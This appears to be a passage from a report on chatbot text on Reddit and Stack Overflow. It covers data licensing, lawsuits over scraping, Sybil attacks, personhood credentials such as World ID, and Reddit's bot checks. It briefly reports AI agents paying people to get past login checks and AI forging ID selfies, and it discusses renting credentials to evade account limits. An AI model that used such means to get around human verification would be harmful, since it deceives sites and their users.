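Google now uses such text to write answers. AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results, and AI Mode replaces the results with a conversation. In July 2026, amid rumours of a break between Google and Reddit, Reddit's CEO, Huffman, said that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit", as Bell (2026) reports in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*. Investors had hoped for new licences in that month's results, but there were none, and Reddit's shares fell 21%, their worst fall ever, according to The Straits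 Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

By October Huffman had a more specific complaint, that AI Mode "does not drive traffic" (Southern, 2026, *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*). Reddit told shareholders that visits from search engines had fallen "meaningfully" and that, if this went on, its daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage from 130 million before the end of the year. Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) describes AI search as cutting off the visitors that publishers and social media companies need to sell advertising.

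Reddit responded by announcing a test that would require people to log in to read most of the site. One purpose is to keep AI companies from scraping it, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). The others are to protect engagement and target advertisements better. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) notes that the homepage will stay open to everyone. Huffman also wants people who arrive from a search engine to see the post they clicked on, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026).

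Reddit would risk less than it might seem by blocking Google's crawler. About 78 million of its 130 million daily users browse without logging in, but the people who log in and use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. As Google keeps more visitors for itself, Reddit has less to lose from blocking the crawler and a stronger position in its talks with Google. Google can reply that Reddit would gain few new members if it were missing from search.

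In its third-quarter filing, Reddit listed whether to renew existing licensing deals among its open decisions, and it has announced no renewal with either company. It also warned that competing AI tools may in some cases have learned from Reddit's content.

A login requirement would make the licensed data more valuable, since fewer people could get the same text elsewhere. It would also make the data harder to check, because Common Crawl and most university researchers collect pages without logging in, and much of what outsiders know about model output on Reddit comes from those copies.

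### Suing the companies that didn't pay

Reddit can charge for its data only if taking it for free is difficult or risky. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had tried to access Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. Anthropic disputed the claims.

Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they write and only give the site permission to use it. Reddit therefore based its case against Anthropic mainly on its user agreement, which forbids commercial scraping, and on unfair competition. It also argued that Anthropic had no way of learning which posts users had deleted, because Reddit sends deletion notices only to licensees.

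In October 2025, Reddit filed a second suit, in New York, against the AI search company Perplexity and three firms it accused of scraping: Oxylabs, AWMProxy and SerpApi. Reddit said the three had collected its posts from Google's results pages instead of from Reddit itself. To prove this, Reddit had published a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach. It said the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Perplexity defended its use of public information.

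If that description is accurate, a comment could pass through Google and a scraping firm before it reached the chatbot, and each step can remove part of the record. A search result may show two lines of the comment without the commenter's account, and it won't change when a moderator deletes the original. Text taken this way is the same text that Google licenses, but without most of its provenance.

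### Contributors who object

People who wrote the posts get no share of these payments, and some have protested. More than 8,000 subreddits closed temporarily in June 2023, but that protest was mostly about the popular independent apps that Reddit's new API prices forced to shut down.

Stack Overflow bans answers written by chatbots, but in May 2023 the company told moderators to stop deleting most answers merely because they suspected a chatbot had written them. It argued that detectors were wrongly flagging too many users. Many moderators went on strike from June until August, when they and the company agreed on new rules. A developer who licenses answers from that summer will probably get more model output than the ban suggests.

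The OpenAI deal in May 2024 set off another protest. Some contributors tried to delete their best answers or replace them with complaints about the deal, but moderators restored the answers and suspended several accounts. Stack Overflow's terms put contributors' text under a Creative Commons licence that they can't withdraw, so anyone can reuse it with credit. The site also stops people from deleting an answer that the asker has accepted.

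Protesters objected partly over credit, since a model trained on people's answers doesn't normally name the people who wrote them. OpenAI's promise to credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT covers answers that ChatGPT looks up, and is much harder to apply to what a model learned in training.

Reddit's users have more control because they can delete or overwrite any of their comments. During the 2023 protest, some ran programs that overwrote everything they had posted. A licensee that honours those changes loses comments from years when almost nobody was posting model output, but anyone who kept a copy from 2019 still has them.

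## Can a site prove that a person is posting?

A data licence shows the buyer which account posted a comment, but one person may run hundreds of accounts. Sites can check who is behind an account, and the strictest checks can limit each person to one or a few accounts, but no existing check shows that the person wrote the text.

### One person, many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, studied networks that guard against faulty computers by giving several of them the same job. This safeguard fails if one attacker secretly controls most of the computers doing the job. Forum votes have the same weakness. A hundred upvotes are good evidence for an answer if a hundred readers tried it, but its author may have cast them all, which would make them worthless.

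Douceur showed that without a trusted central agency to certify identities, one person can always pose as many, except under unrealistic conditions such as everyone having equal resources. If a forum makes every new account solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour, an attacker with 100 computers can still open 100 accounts an hour.

Most sites have relied on weaker barriers, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles in which visitors pick out traffic lights. Porcelli (2026) reports in *Clear Human Web* that by 2010 people were solving them for customers for as little as a dollar per thousand. A program can now pass every challenge in one widely used version with no more attempts than a person needs.

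### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a kind of certificate that would let people show a site that they are real without showing who they are. It relies on two things that AI can't do, which are to pass as a person offline and to break modern cryptography. The process has four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. It might compare passport numbers or iris patterns with those of earlier applicants, or rely on people already enrolled to vouch for newcomers.
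2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number and a matching public key. The issuer adds the key to its list of valid keys and never sees the secret.
3. When the person signs up to a forum, the phone proves that it holds the secret behind one of the keys on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The phone also computes a code, called a nullifier, from the secret and the forum's name. The same person always gets the same code on that forum, so the forum can refuse a second account. Other sites get different codes, which they can't match with the forum's.

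Here is a simplified example, with small numbers, of how steps 3 and 4 can work. Everyone divides each result by 23 and keeps only the remainder. The person's secret is 6. Their public key is 8, the remainder from 5⁶ (15,625). The forum's base number is 7, so the person's code there is 4, the remainder from 7⁶. A review site's base number is 11, so their code there is 9, the remainder from 11⁶.

To prove that it knows 6, the secret behind the key 8, the phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. The forum replies with a random challenge, say 4. The phone computes 3 + 4 × 6 = 27, subtracts 22 because the remainders of powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, and sends 5. The forum then checks that 5⁵ and 10 × 8⁴ leave the same remainder, which is 20 here. The answer doesn't reveal the secret because the forum never learns the random number. Someone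 without the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance.

Real systems use numbers far too large to guess. They also hide the public key, which the forum could see in this example, and prove that the same secret produced both the key and the forum's code.

The number of accounts one person can have depends on how many issuers a forum accepts. If it accepts three and allows one account per credential, a person who enrols with all three can have three accounts, which is still far fewer than a spammer needs. Adler and colleagues accept the extra accounts because a single issuer would have too much power.

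European governments may become the largest issuers. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet, with the first due by December 2026. Porcelli proposes that an issuer check the identity record in the wallet and return a batch of anonymous tokens, which the person's browser redeems at websites. But current wallets let users delete a pseudonym and get another, so the limit on tokens would apply to each pseudonym rather than each person. Porcelli also acknowledges that comments and votes require a site to recognise returning visitors, which the tokens don't allow. A separate code for each site would solve that, but no wallet offers one yet.

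### World ID

The largest attempt at such a system is World ID, which Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, launched under the name Worldcoin. A user looks into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and irises, and the system checks that nobody with the same irises has enrolled before.

World says it has verified about 18 million people, up from 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. If all 18 million used Reddit every day, they would make up 14% of its daily users. In October 2026 World released its identity app in more than 150 countries, but people must still visit an Orb to prove that they are unique individuals, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

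World has paid people in its own cryptocurrency to enrol, and several regulators have objected. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) lists the main cases. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there, because the payments had induced people to consent. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 for a similar reason. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project, although Adler and colleagues note that some governments have since lifted restrictions.

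The payments may also make the credentials less reliable, because a person who enrolled for the money and has no other use for a World ID loses little by lending it to someone else.

World's main defence against lending is to check the face again. Its product for Zoom video calls compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and with frames from the call, then shows a "Human" badge beside the participant. The check stays valid for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. A forum has no video, so it would have to rely on the selfie.

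Rechecking can also involve more handling of biometric data. World's existing face check runs on the user's phone, but *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design that sends the raw images to a sealed-off computer in the cloud.

Altman's interests also complicate World's role. OpenAI's models write some of the text that makes proof of personhood useful, and Reddit, in which he held a large stake in 2024, is a possible World ID customer.

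### What each check proves

Most sites use simpler checks, such as passkeys. A passkey is a secret that a device stores for one account and uses only after someone unlocks the device, for example with Face ID, Apple's face recognition. The site receives confirmation that someone unlocked the device, but not the face scan. One phone can hold passkeys for 50 accounts.

A phone number check shows that someone could receive a text message. People can get virtual numbers in bulk, and software can read the verification codes. Government ID is harder to obtain in quantity, but Adler and colleagues warn that AI can produce a convincing selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and that criminals buy photographs of real people with their passports. Some passports have a chip with signed data that a phone can read, which is much harder to fake than a photograph.

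| Check | Someone is present | The person is unique | A person wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or Face ID | Probably, at that moment | No | No |
| Phone number | Weak evidence | No | No |
| Government ID | Usually, if the check includes a live face, though fakes can pass | Mostly, if the checker remembers which documents people have used | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes at enrolment, and later only if the issuer checks again | Yes, up to one credential per issuer, unless people share theirs | No |

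The last column is the same throughout because all four checks concern the account holder, who can still paste in a chatbot's reply. A signed record of how someone typed a comment would be better evidence that they wrote it, though not proof.

### Reddit's checks

Reddit announced its approach on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". A permitted bot gets an "[App]" label beside its name when its developer registers it. PPC Land notes that a moderator who uses a script to help with moderation could also get the label, even if they write every comment by hand.

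Reddit asks for proof of a human only when an account looks automated. One sign is how quickly the account tries to write or post, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman said these requests would be "rare". Accounts that fail the check may be restricted. For now, Reddit uses passkeys and Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

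Huffman admitted that passkeys show that a human probably did something but don't prove that the person is distinct from other users. He was more positive about World ID, which Reddit is considering, because it can show that someone is a distinct person without a name or government document. He ranked government ID last and said that Reddit would use it only where the law requires. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that he also promised that no system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit or their username to the company doing the check.

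Passkeys should stop programs that run entirely unattended, but they won't stop a spammer who is willing to complete the checks on a phone. If Reddit challenged all 200 of a spammer's accounts and each check took ten seconds, the spammer would finish in about 33 minutes.

Checking only suspicious accounts also leaves most accounts unchecked. A careful operator who posts at a human pace may never be asked for proof. Novaknown reports that, as of November 2026, Reddit was still asking for proof only from accounts it already suspected.

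Reddit appears not to have published any results from these checks, such as how many accounts it challenged, how many failed, and how many of the failed accounts belonged to real people. The spam figures it gave in July come from its filters, a separate system.

Some users fear that Reddit will mistake them for bots. One said Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated and had not restored it after she sent videos of herself. Because Reddit treats users' reports as evidence, a hostile group could report people with unpopular opinions to force them through a check. Huffman described no specific safeguard against this in his post.

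In December 2026 Reddit expanded a different check, on users' ages. It said it would restrict mature content for accounts it identifies as teenagers', and that some users may have to verify their age through the company Persona, though the vast majority would not. Sanders (2026), in *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*, reports that many users still said they might delete their accounts if they had to show government ID. Angry comments don't reliably predict how many people will leave, but they show that a broader identity check might be very unpopular.

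### Rented and sold credentials

A credential limits fake accounts only if people don't share it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets one credential verify many accounts. People would pass the checks and then hand the accounts to AI. Even if a site allows only one account per person, someone can still hand over that account. *zk-X509* (2026), which describes a related identity system, treats this as a limitation of every credential, because cryptography can't stop a willing owner from lending one.

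Idena, a small network, verified people with tests they all took at the same time. Its members' accounts ended up in hidden pools, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid participants for access to their keys. Porcelli cites a study that found that 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. Each account had a real person behind it, but the people did not act independently.

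Defenders of credentials reply that renting people costs more than buying accounts. Old Reddit accounts are advertised at 56 cents each, so a hundred would cost $56. Porcelli cites a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for jobs that include getting past login checks. If renting a credential cost the same, a hundred would cost $2,500. That price would deter many spammers, though perhaps not a company launching a profitable supplement.

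A ban would also be harder to escape. A spammer whose account Reddit bans today can cheaply buy another. If each person had one code, Reddit could permanently refuse the credential behind a banned account, and the spammer would need to recruit someone new to lend one. The person who lent the banned credential could no longer open a Reddit account.

Issuers can make credentials harder to lend by having them expire quickly or by repeating the face check. Legal penalties and secrets locked inside a smart card may also help. Porcelli mentions an untested idea in which anyone who helps a buyer use a credential risks letting the buyer steal its secret. Few people would want to sell to spammers if they had to trust them not to do this.

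### Exclusion and the power of issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. Iris scans could reach many of them, but only where there is an Orb to scan them. European wallets leave out people who live elsewhere and anyone without a suitable device. If a forum hid or marked down unverified posts, the people affected would mostly be poor, displaced or wary of officials. Adler and colleagues recommend that sites accept several issuers and keep credentials optional for basic services.

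An issuer can also abuse its position. A hostile government could refuse or revoke dissidents' credentials. A corrupt issuer could invent thousands of people, and sites would struggle to notice because the cryptography that protects real users also hides the fake ones. In Porcelli's analysis, every site that accepts such an issuer lets machines in until it stops trusting the issuer.

Several issuers would limit the damage any one could do, but each extra issuer also lets a person hold another credential. The market may not support many issuers anyway. In the US states that require age checks, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that run the checks.

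### Anonymity and candid posts

The cryptography prevents sites from tracing a credential from one site to another, but they can still recognise a visitor's internet address or browser. A government that issues credentials would also know who had enrolled, even if it could not see what they posted.

The code for each site raises another difficulty, because it links a person's accounts on that site. Suppose a woman opens a new account to ask r/legaladvice how to leave a violent husband, because he knows her usual username. Reddit would refuse the new account if it allowed only one per person, and if it allowed several under the same code, it could see that both accounts belonged to the same person.

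A forum could allow each person three accounts. The person's phone would compute a code for each account from a secret, the forum's name and a number from 1 to 3, and a proof would show that the number was in that range without revealing it. The forum could not tell that the three codes belonged to the same person. But if it banned one account, the person would still have the other two. Adler and colleagues mention a limit of three unlinked accounts as one option.

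People also have to believe that the system keeps them anonymous. Few users can check a zero-knowledge proof, and someone who fears exposure may stay silent even if the mathematics is sound. Adler and colleagues treat this as a risk to free expression. Forums could lose first-hand accounts of abuse, illness and debt.

Credentials might help some people speak more freely. If moderators mistook an expert's account for a bot, as has happened on r/AskHistorians, a credential would show that the account belonged to a person. It would help less if someone accused the expert of pasting in a chatbot's answer.

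### What a check would add to a dataset

Verification would mainly help by limiting how many accounts each person can have, and votes would benefit most. Twenty bought upvotes now cost about 40 cents. If only verified people could vote, with one account each, a seller would need 20 people willing to lend their accounts. A developer building preference data could then treat a vote count as roughly a count of people, though not of independent opinions.

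How much a site can lower its share of model output by removing spammers' accounts depends on who posts that output. Suppose 10% of a forum's posts are model output. If spammers with many accounts posted 40% of that output, removing their accounts would lower the share to 6.3%. If they posted only 10% of it, the share would fall to 9.1%, because ordinary users pasted in the rest. Nobody has published this split for Reddit, but La Cava and colleagues found that flagged users wrote most of their own comments, which suggests that the smaller reduction is more realistic, at least for comments up to 2024.

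A person with one verified account could still have a program post from it all day, so the forum would also need to limit how often each account can post. With one account per person and a posting limit, a developer could estimate how much of a dataset any one person could have supplied.

The codes could also help a developer pool everything that one person wrote before running a detector. But if Reddit passed them to the companies that license its data, those companies could also connect a user's anonymous accounts. Reddit could avoid this by marking each post as verified or unverified and keeping the codes to itself.

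Credentials are more promising for paid annotation, because workers already expect the platform to know who they are. Xu and Malkin suspected that a few operators were running many accounts on Mechanical Turk. Allowing one credential per worker would make that much harder, although each worker could still ask a chatbot for the answers.

Checking that a person is posting would help forums only with posts made after the checks began. People sell old accounts, so a credential someone presents in 2027 doesn't show who was using the account in 2024. Posts from the years just after ChatGPT's release would be no easier to trust than they are now.
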